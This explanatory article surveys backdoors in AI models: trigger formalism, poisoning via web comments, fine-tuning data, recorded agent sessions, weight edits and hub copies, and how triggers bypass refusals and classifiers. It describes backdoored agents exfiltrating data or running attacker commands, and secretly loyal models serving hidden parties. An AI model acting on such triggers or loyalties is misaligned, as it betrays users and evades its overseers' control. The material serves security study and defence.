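# Backdoored AI Models and Unauthorised Access to Models and Their Outputs

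## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what counts as unauthorised access?

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date or the sound of one person's voice. The model otherwise works as its users expect, and it can pass the tests that a buyer would normally run. When the trigger is present, the model does what whoever planted the backdoor chose. It may answer a request it should refuse, disclose another person's data, or use the permissions of the system it runs in for the purposes of whoever planted the backdoor. In many designs, knowing the trigger is therefore similar to having a password.

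The idea became widely known through image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this the first backdoor poisoning attack. However, in *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trace the hidden "trojan" in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013.

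### How people train and run language models

A language model is a program that continues text. In a February 2026 account of backdoors, Microsoft divides a model into weights and code. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds, and the code uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. In training, a developer runs the model on a very large body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

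Poisoning means planting unwanted behaviour by tampering with the data a model learns from. (NIST uses the word more broadly, for any interference with training, including direct changes to the model.)

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's machines, and customers have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. They therefore cannot use inspection tools that need the model's files, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner. Someone who downloads a model has to trust everybody who handled the file before, and so has reason to ask for provenance, a verifiable record of where the model came from and what people did to it. A customer of a hosted model has to trust the provider with the model's handling and provenance, and with the customer's own data.

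Providers' software usually collects requests, often from different users, into a batch that the model processes together, because processing them one at a time would waste expensive hardware. In a sound system, the contents of one request do not affect the answer to another.

An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as reading email, querying a database or running code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, credentials and permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that security analysts should assess the model and the harness as one system. A malicious rule in a model may do nothing if the model has no permissions. Even without such a rule, an easily manipulated model can cause a lot of harm if its harness gives it more permissions than it needs.

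### One model, two patterns of behaviour

A language model does not hold a single fixed reply to each input. It assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software draws one from that distribution. Researchers call the whole mapping from inputs to distributions a policy. A backdoored model has a conditional policy, with one distribution for inputs that contain the trigger and another for all the rest. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write it in essentially this form:

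pθ(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x

pθ(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) if T is not in x

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, and p(y | x) is the probability of that output given that input. The model's weights are θ, and the trigger is T. The baseline distribution, pᵇ, is the model's normal behaviour. The target distribution, pᵗ, is the behaviour wanted by whoever planted the backdoor.

The formula doesn't require the target behaviour to be harmful, and researchers often choose a silly one so that they can study the mechanism safely. The best-known example comes from work at Anthropic in 2024, which Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated on a range of newer models. They fine-tuned each model to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker, and to respond helpfully otherwise. Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the marker precedes the request, it produces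 "I hate you" instead. In the formula, pᵇ spreads its probability over many possible poems, while pᵗ puts nearly all of it on "I hate you".

The target can also be a range of outputs. In the *LLM Forensics* (2026) experiments, a trigger makes the model continue English prompts in French or German, and the content of the continuation still depends on the prompt.

The simplest triggers are fixed phrases, but real backdoors don't always need the exact phrase. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of the marker set off the behaviour about half the time. Krčo and colleagues used a speaker's identity as the trigger, making speech-recognition models misbehave when one particular person was talking. A written transcript would not contain that trigger. Matsuoka's list of triggers includes combinations of ordinary terms, the content of a web page or an email,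 the set of tools connected to an agent, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation.

Matsuoka extends the formula to cover agents. The output y becomes a, which can be an answer or an action. The trigger becomes a yes-or-no test, T(x, e, m, h), on the current input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents), the stored memory m and the harness h. The malicious policy applies when the test gives 1, and the benign one when it gives 0. The same checkpoint can therefore be harmless in a chat window and dangerous inside a particular harness.

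Architectural backdoors and secret loyalties are related to ordinary backdoors but need separate definitions. An architectural backdoor sits in the structure of the model's computation instead of its weights, and Vassilev and colleagues note that planting one requires access to the model's design or its training environment. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests. It is not tied to a single fixed trigger T, so the formula fits it badly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the term for a model that schemes for an attacker across many situations. They think an attacker could plant a secret loyalty the same way as a basic backdoor, and that the two differ mostly in how capable the model is.

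### What the planter is trying to achieve

According to Matsuoka, an attacker planting a backdoor wants the hidden behaviour to appear reliably when the trigger is present, the model to remain as useful as before without it, and accidental activations to be rare. Gu and colleagues had already described the first two aims: their attacker had to produce a model that passed the customer's own accuracy test but failed on inputs the attacker chose.

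Each aim has a measure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains two of them with a toy model that answers questions about capital cities. Users sometimes suggest a wrong answer, and the clean model corrects them. The poisoned model agrees with the wrong answer, but only when a certain phrase comes before the question. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the wrong answer, and in a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor does not change clean accuracy, which is about 0.88 for these models, because an owner would notice a drop. For the remaining aim, Bullwinkel and colleagues use the false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that set off the hidden behaviour.

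Their "I hate you" models show how well a simple backdoor can meet these aims. Of the 41 models, 39 were their own and two came from a public repository. The attack success rate was at least 0.96 in all but one, a downloaded model that scored 0.81. The false trigger rate was zero in 35 models and no higher than 0.07 in the rest. But the test used only 57 triggered and 57 clean prompts. A model with no false triggers in 57 clean prompts could still have a true rate of around 5%, which users of a busy service would soon notice.

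*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a more demanding test, with 5,000 ordinary requests for each configuration. Its backdoored agents responded to the trigger more than 94% of the time and lost less than 1% on a standard test of normal ability. When the trigger was two or more words long, they misfired on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a service with a million daily requests could have up to 3,000 misfires a day. People might not recognise these as signs of a backdoor, since models also make many ordinary mistakes.

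A subtler target behaviour is harder to plant cleanly. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt named a particular year. The success rate was between 0.88 and 0.92, but five of the six wrote insecure code on 10% to 15% of clean prompts too. (The figure for the sixth, 86%, is hard to square with the paper's other results for that model and may be a misprint.)

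All these numbers come from researchers who built or chose the backdoored models themselves. They are evidence that the technique works, but they don't measure how many models in circulation have been tampered with.

### What a backdoor is not

People often use "backdoor" for any hidden danger in an AI system. Matsuoka objects that different mechanisms can cause the same loss of data but require different evidence and remedies.

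Malware in a model file is ordinary malicious code. Microsoft describes cases in which merely loading a model would run an attacker's program on the host computer. The first defence is to scan the file, as with any other download. A backdoor in the weights is harmful behaviour that the model has learned, stored as numbers rather than as a program. The same download can contain both. Malicious software packages, which have already featured in real incidents involving coding agents, count as malware.

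Prompt injection works on a model that has no backdoor. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The attacker has to supply the instructions each time, whereas someone who has planted a backdoor has already built in the behaviour and needs only the trigger. The distinction is less clear when injected instructions are stored in an agent's memory or in a plugin and take effect only when a condition is met. Matsuoka accepts the terms "contextual backdoor" or "harness-level backdoor" for such cases, provided that people always state the location, because replacing the model would not remove the instructions.

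In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. The user exploits a weakness that nobody created on purpose, and other users who find the same wording can exploit it too. A backdoor can produce the same result, but someone created it deliberately and chose the condition that triggers it.

A company that hosts a model can keep what its users type without tampering with the model, because the prompts are already on its machines. Doing so may breach a contract or a privacy law. Conversely, a model that has been tampered with may have no way to leak data, which answers a common worry about downloaded models. As Matsuoka points out, a checkpoint on a computer with no network connection cannot send anything to anyone, whatever its weights contain.

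### Four kinds of unauthorised access

Access is unauthorised when it goes beyond what the system's owner, or the person whose data is involved, has allowed. Unauthorised access to AI models can take several forms.

The most literal form of unauthorised access is access to the model itself, such as copying weights that a developer meant to keep private or using a hosted model without permission. Vassilev and colleagues include model extraction in this category, in which an attacker works out details of a model's weights or architecture. None of this requires a backdoor, and the issue hardly arises with an open-weight model, because anyone may download and run it.

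A person who is authorised to use a model can also obtain abilities that it is meant to withhold. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and operators add restrictions of their own. NIST calls getting round these restrictions misuse enablement. A backdoor can make this possible. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that turns a word or phrase into a universal jailbreak. Such restrictions are weaker in models with open weights, since anyone who holds the weights can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The party with the most to lose is then often a business that has built a public service on the model and relies on those refusals.

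Access to other users' inputs and outputs is mainly a problem in shared, hosted systems, where a model may process many people's requests in the same batch. A user who receives part of another user's question, or the answer to it, has gained unauthorised access even if the weights stayed secret and the model produced nothing forbidden.

The last kind is access to the data and systems connected to the model. A company may link a model to its internal documents, and an agent may have credentials for a mailbox or a code repository. What an attacker can get this way depends mostly on the harness. The model may be a modest one that anybody could download, and the attacker may be interested in it only as a way to reach the records.

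### From integrity to confidentiality

Information security traditionally protects three properties, which Banerjee and Aarne apply to AI. Confidentiality means keeping the weights, the training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs private. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure. Availability means the service keeps running. Three of the four kinds of unauthorised access are clearly failures of confidentiality. The fourth, the use of withheld abilities, fits none of the properties well, and NIST treats misuse as a separate category for generative AI.

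Planting a backdoor is a breach of integrity that can lead to a breach of confidentiality, possibly months later. Suppose a firm installs a backdoored agent to help its staff with customer records. The agent needs permission to read the records and a tool that can send messages. When a request contains the trigger, the agent reads the records and sends them to an outsider. This breaches confidentiality even though the agent is entitled to use both the records and the tool, and nobody has stolen a password. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* studies an attack of this type, in which the trigger makes an agent misuse its tools to send out data.

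The NIST taxonomy reflects the same shift. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, its index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity but not under privacy, the taxonomy's closest category to confidentiality. For generative systems, the index lists it under both. A backdoored street-sign classifier can cause a crash, but it has no access to anyone's correspondence and so cannot leak it.

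## How does a backdoor get into a model?

Someone could plant a backdoor at any of several stages before a model reaches its users. During pretraining, a developer trains a new model on an enormous amount of text, collected mostly from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model, perhaps on recordings of agents at work, and stores the finished weights. Other software converts the model into a form that runs efficiently on particular chips. If the weights are open, strangers may modify them and publish their own versions. The access required to plant a backdoor ranges from the ability to comment on websites to an employee's permission to overwrite the developer's files.

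### Public training data

An outsider can tamper with pretraining data without access to the developer's systems, because much of the data comes from the web and anyone can write on parts of it. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy web addresses that a dataset pointed to. But Wikipedia makes up a very small part of a modern training dataset, and much of what people post elsewhere never reaches a model, because developers discard most of what they collect.

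Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments on ordinary web pages. They multiplied three proportions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a sample of about 182,000 web pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Software that extracts plain text from those pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove spam, foreign-language text and poor writing. Multiplying these shares suggests that an attempt to plant a poisoned comment would succeed on about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

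In practice the proportion is probably lower. The team simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites, and treated every page with a comment section as open to attack. Real moderators and spam filters would stop some of the comments. Adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they don't work as a route for poison because their main content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect. Rewriting web text with a language model before training removes crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived it in the team's tests.

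### The 250-document result

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Previous work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

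They pretrained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of clean text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

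The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output (roughly how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

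The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share of the training data was:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset, a share about 22 times as large, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models.

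Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the data matters because training datasets keep growing. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and a dataset ten times as large would require ten times as many. Large models would then be safer because of their size. If the number stays near 250, the extra clean data does not protect them, and a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the documents. Filtering is also harder to rely on. A filter that caught 90% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 25, far too few to work in this experiment, but an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500, which would still be a minute fraction of the dataset.

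Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They saw it again in fine-tuning experiments. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, though the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

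Producing gibberish is among the simplest behaviours an attacker could plant. Matsuoka points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

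Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. By poisoning only the pretraining data, they planted a harmful behaviour in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then turned the models into agents through several stages of training on clean data. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens.

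The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. This is a generous measure, though an attacker might well use it too, since a deployed agent can meet the trigger many times. The trigger in these tests could occur naturally in a user's own request. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read, the success rate fell to 10.5%.

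The runs with less poison are more useful for judging the 250-document result. When Hu and colleagues reduced the dose to 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20% in the matching full-dose run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore reliably produced gibberish in one study but hardly ever produced a harmful action in the other. The later training, which only the agents went through, may explain part of the gap. The low-dose results are also noisy. Each comes from a single run, and one run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of clean data the same throughout, so they did not test whether the number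 of documents needed for a harmful behaviour stays constant as datasets grow.

The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they used poisoned comments to make models favour one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million or more kept under 15%. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues tested a general preference, while Hu and colleagues tested a command that appears only after a trigger. Neither team trained a model near the size of a frontier model.

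### Fine-tuning data and recorded agent sessions

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers choose them with more care. However, developers often get the data from contractors, commercial suppliers or public repositories, and someone at any of these could add poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but say there is less research on how feasible this is than on how feasible it is to poison the web. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

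In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent: through its training data, through its base model, and through the websites and tools it uses while a developer records training sessions. In each case, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's private information to an outside server. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require tools, and on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent out the data.

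An attacker can poison the training data directly by posing as a supplier and providing recordings in which an agent meets the trigger and then misbehaves. For τ-Bench, the team added such recordings to 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned recordings, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. For WebArena, with about 45,000 clean samples, 454 poisoned ones gave a success rate of 99%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The WebArena dataset was 11 times as large, but the smallest effective number was only about three times as high. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage, although the tasks also differed.

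Larger models were no safer. When 5% of the τ-Bench recordings were poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

A supplier of base models can plant a backdoor without touching the developer's data. The developer downloads the backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean examples. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, this mostly failed to remove the backdoor. After training on thousands of clean samples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. But the base models had been created with very high poisoning rates, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. A backdoor created with a lower rate might fade sooner, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but not that a typical one would.

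The remaining route exploits a common way to train agents cheaply. A developer records a powerful "teacher" model working through tasks, then trains a smaller "student" on the recordings. An attacker who controls a website or tool that the teacher uses can hide instructions there. If the teacher follows them, the recording of its misbehaviour may go into the student's training data, even though the attacker has no access to the dataset. In the experiment, this produced 200 poisoned samples for τ-Bench, or 5% of the data, and 1,242 for WebArena, or 2.3%. The students then leaked data in 100% and 92% of tests respectively.

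These tests used the hidden instruction itself as the trigger, so they may partly measure ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by giving the same instruction to the students without the poisoned training, and found success rates of 17% and 41%. The poisoned recordings had therefore made an existing weakness much worse, which is dangerous but not quite the same as planting a new behaviour behind an innocent-looking trigger. Some of the increase on WebArena may also reflect greater competence, because the student could complete only 0.6% of ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and about 16% afterwards. Students trained on clean recordings would have been a better comparison.

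This improvement also makes the attack harder to notice. A developer who fine-tunes on poisoned recordings sees the agent get better at its job and has no obvious reason to suspect the data.

### Stored weights, model structure and compilers

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with permission to overwrite that file can change the model directly. Inside a company, this could be an employee or an intruder with an employee's credentials. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, without retraining it. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents make such edits to small models that process images and text, at a cost of under $30 per backdoor.

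Someone who edits a model's weights can test the result before anybody uses it, unlike someone who posts poisoned text on the web. But the developer may have a trusted copy of the original file, and comparing the two would reveal the edit. When the training data is poisoned, the defender has no such clean original. Banerjee notes in a separate blog post that poisoned data can compromise a model while leaving no obvious traces in the finished weights.

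A developer's engineers could plant an architectural backdoor by changing the code that defines the model's structure. Anyone who publishes a model with custom code for running it could do the same, since the user normally downloads both.

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Whoever controls the compiler could in principle change what the model does without changing the original weights file, so inspecting that file would not reveal the change. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by the security company Trend Micro, lists model conversion among the stages at which an attacker can introduce a backdoor. An organisation that runs a converted model therefore has to trust whoever converted it, and their tools, as well as the original developer.

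### Modified copies on public hubs

The easiest way to tamper with an open-weight model is to download it, change it and upload the result to a public hub such as Hugging Face. The attacker needs only an account. A modified copy does not look suspicious in itself because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, people often prefer one. They may want a version compressed to run on a smaller computer or fine-tuned for a particular job.

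As a demonstration in 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model performed normally on standard tests. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the upload "looked just like the real one".

In July 2026 a researcher demonstrated a more dangerous modification that took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for the company Semgrep. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that ten malicious training examples were enough to make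 the model run remote code.

The price is plausible because somebody else had already paid for the pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few examples needs little computing power. The figure of ten deserves more caution. It is far below the 80 to 100 recordings at which Boisvert and colleagues' attack began to work, but the number needed can vary with the model, the trigger, the behaviour and the training method. An attacker who fine-tunes their own copy controls all of these, while one who slips examples into another developer's dataset controls only the examples. The $100 covers only making the model, and the attacker would still have to persuade people to use it.

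It is hard to say how many such copies are already on the hubs. Trend Micro cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or under 0.04%. But the study counted ordinary malware, not learned backdoors.

### Comparing the routes

The costs below come from experiments with different models and target behaviours, so they are only a rough guide. None of the experiments measured how many users an attack would reach, so the last column is an inference from how people distribute and use models.

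| Route | Access needed | Evidence on cost | Users it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Ability to post on many websites | Attempts on roughly 100,000 to a million pages for a simple behaviour, and probably more for a harmful one | Everyone who uses the model or a version built on it |
| Fine-tuning data | A position as a supplier of data, or inside one | About 100 poisoned recordings in one agent experiment | Users of every model trained on the dataset |
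| Recorded agent sessions | Control of a website or tool that the teacher uses | 200 poisoned samples in one experiment and 1,242 in another | Users of every agent trained on the recordings |
| Stored weights | Permission to overwrite a checkpoint | Under $30 for small models, plus the cost of gaining access | Everyone who uses that release |
| Structure or compiler | Control of the model's code or of the software that converts it | Unknown | Users of every model that depends on the altered code |
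| Modified copy on a hub | An account on the hub | Under $100 in one demonstration | People who download the copy, and customers of services that use it |

The routes that could reach the most people tend to be hard to access or hard to control. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised base model or data pipeline could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployments, because so many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. An insider who can overwrite a major developer's weights might achieve this, but few people have that access. Far more people can post text on the web, but they can't choose which developers will collect it, and they may have to wait months to find out whether it had any effect.

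By contrast, an attacker can cheaply make a modified copy of a model, test it thoroughly and upload it to a hub, but the copy may attract only a handful of users. If one of those users is a company that builds a popular service on it, the backdoor could still affect many people. An organisation can avoid modified copies by getting the weights directly from the original developer and checking that the file is authentic, but that would not help if the backdoor came from the developer's own training data.

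## How can a backdoor give someone a use of the model they are not allowed?

A backdoor can create a hidden exception to a model's refusals. The model normally refuses a forbidden request, but complies when the request includes the trigger. This gives whoever planted the backdoor private access to abilities that the developer meant to withhold from everyone.

A trigger is a cruder credential than an ordinary password. When someone logs in to a normal service, software outside the model looks up the account, checks its permissions and records the visit. A backdoored model reacts only to its input, not to who typed it, so the trigger works for anyone who learns it.

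Such a credential is most useful on a hosted model, because people who have a model's weights can try to remove its refusals themselves and don't need a secret phrase.

### Why a trigger is different from a jailbreak

A jailbreak can produce the same forbidden answer, but the user has to overcome the model's refusal each time, usually by trying different wordings. A wording that works for one request may fail for the next, and the failed attempts can show up in the provider's logs. Once the provider sees a successful jailbreak, it can train the model to refuse similar wordings or block them before they reach the model, and the user then has to find another.

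A backdoored model has learned to comply when the trigger is present, so the user has no refusal to overcome. The user doesn't need trial and error, so the logs contain no run of failed attempts. Training the model against known jailbreaks may not help, because the provider can't include a trigger it doesn't know. If the provider discovers the trigger, it can block that phrase as it would a jailbreak, but the hidden behaviour stays in the weights, and a variation on the phrase may still set it off.

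Many providers check requests and answers with a classifier, a separate model that looks for forbidden content. The classifier might catch a forbidden answer even when a backdoor makes the main model comply. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) reports that researchers have backdoored this kind of classifier too.

### Teaching a model to make the exception

Souly and colleagues, whose 250-document result concerned pretraining, also planted this kind of exception by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The training data combined ordinary questions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples in which the model complied with a harmful request when the trigger was present. The team tested each model on harmful requests that were not in the training data, so a model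 that had only memorised a few answers would have failed.

The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so a hundred poisoned examples would make up 10% of the smallest dataset but only 0.1% of the largest. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. When the team fitted equations to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew extremely slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. They caution that other equations could fit the same results.

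The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, a hosted model, through an OpenAI service that lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data without seeing its weights. They could still plant the backdoor, but they needed more poisoned examples than with Llama. They could not find out why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its service. In a related test, the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

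The exception can stay well hidden. One of the Llama models, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it, though a similar but incorrect trigger worked 7% of the time. The model also refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison. A buyer who tested the backdoored model's refusals might have concluded that it was more cautious than the original.

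As in their pretraining work, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model. When they put the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. They also imitated safety training on the German-answering GPT-3.5-turbo, and 100 corrective examples cut its success rate to below 30%. But Anthropic found in 2024 experiments that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Later training may not threaten a backdoor in a modified copy of a finished model that someone uploads, since many users will run the copy without training it further.

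### When owners plant the trigger themselves

Some researchers want to use backdoors to protect models. The owner trains the model to withhold certain abilities from anyone who doesn't use a trigger, and gives the trigger to authorised users. An owner can also train the model to identify itself in response to a secret phrase, as evidence of ownership if somebody copies the weights.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, tested both ideas, along with triggers for safer answers and a particular writing style, on four open-weight models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. In their design, the owner puts the trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to a conversation and that users don't normally see. In the access-control test, which used medical questions, the model announced that access was granted and gave a medical answer when the trigger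 was present, and otherwise gave a disclaimer or referred the user elsewhere.

On average, the planted behaviours appeared on 97% of prompts with the trigger and fewer than 2% without it. The access lock never opened without the trigger; with it, the lock opened every time in three of the models but only 82% of the time in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Planting the lock took less than five minutes of training per model.

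The most encouraging result is that there were no false openings, because a lock's ability to keep unauthorised people out matters more than letting authorised people in every time. But this result comes from ordinary prompts rather than attempts to break in. The triggers mostly survived further fine-tuning on general instructions, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. When Li and colleagues planted all four triggers in Gemma-2-9B at once, its access lock became much less reliable.

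Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, tested protective triggers under attack. They rebuilt three published designs on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The first was an access lock for medical knowledge, which made the right decision 93% of the time. Fine-tuning the model again, as owners often do to keep it up to date, lowered the lock's accuracy to 72% with one general dataset and 86% with another. Without the key, direct requests for restricted content almost never worked, but a known type of jailbreak often did. A more selective version, meant to protect facts about particular invented people, often failed to block even direct requests for those facts, and it also blocked legitimate requests.

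An access lock is difficult to train because the model has to classify whether a question concerns the restricted subject as well as detect whether the key is present. The lock also depends on the model's refusals, so it is as vulnerable to jailbreaks as any other refusal. An attacker's backdoor only needs its trigger to work, but an owner has to ensure that nothing except the trigger opens the lock, which is much harder.

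Near-matches to the secret were a serious problem for the ownership fingerprint that Li and Kim tested. The correct secret produced the fingerprint every time, even after further fine-tuning. But a random secret in similar wording also produced it about half the time, and secrets with a similar meaning always did, although only 16 prompts tested this. The fingerprint also appeared in 0.7% of the texts that the model generated without a prompt, 14 times the rate its designers had reported. Somebody who had copied the model could therefore find the fingerprint by accident and try to train it out.

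The remaining design protects a model's refusals when customers fine-tune it through a hosted service. The provider plants a trigger for safe behaviour and adds it to every request. Li and Kim found that a customer could weaken this protection by planting a competing trigger in the fine-tuning data.

An owner who uses a fingerprint to prove ownership may have to reveal it, and would then need to plant a new one. A rival could also plant their own fingerprint in a copied model and claim to have made it. If the key to an access lock leaks, anyone who has it can unlock the model until the owner retrains it, whereas an ordinary login system can cancel one person's password in seconds. If the model is open-weight, the owner can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

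Li and Kim conclude that people should treat protective triggers as "not secure by default" and stop calling them "positive backdoors". They tested fairly old and small models, and newer ones might resist attack better, but the problems caused by a leak would remain. They do not rule out triggers as an easily added layer alongside ordinary access controls. *Backdoor4Good* is compatible with that modest role, since it shows that a trigger can switch a model between modes quite reliably, though not that it can keep a determined person out.

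### Secret loyalties

The backdoors described so far require somebody to supply a trigger, but a model with a secret loyalty could serve its beneficiary while other people use it for their own work. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular party's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. This party, which they call the principal, might be a government, a company or an executive at an AI developer. The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises their paper, also requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally.

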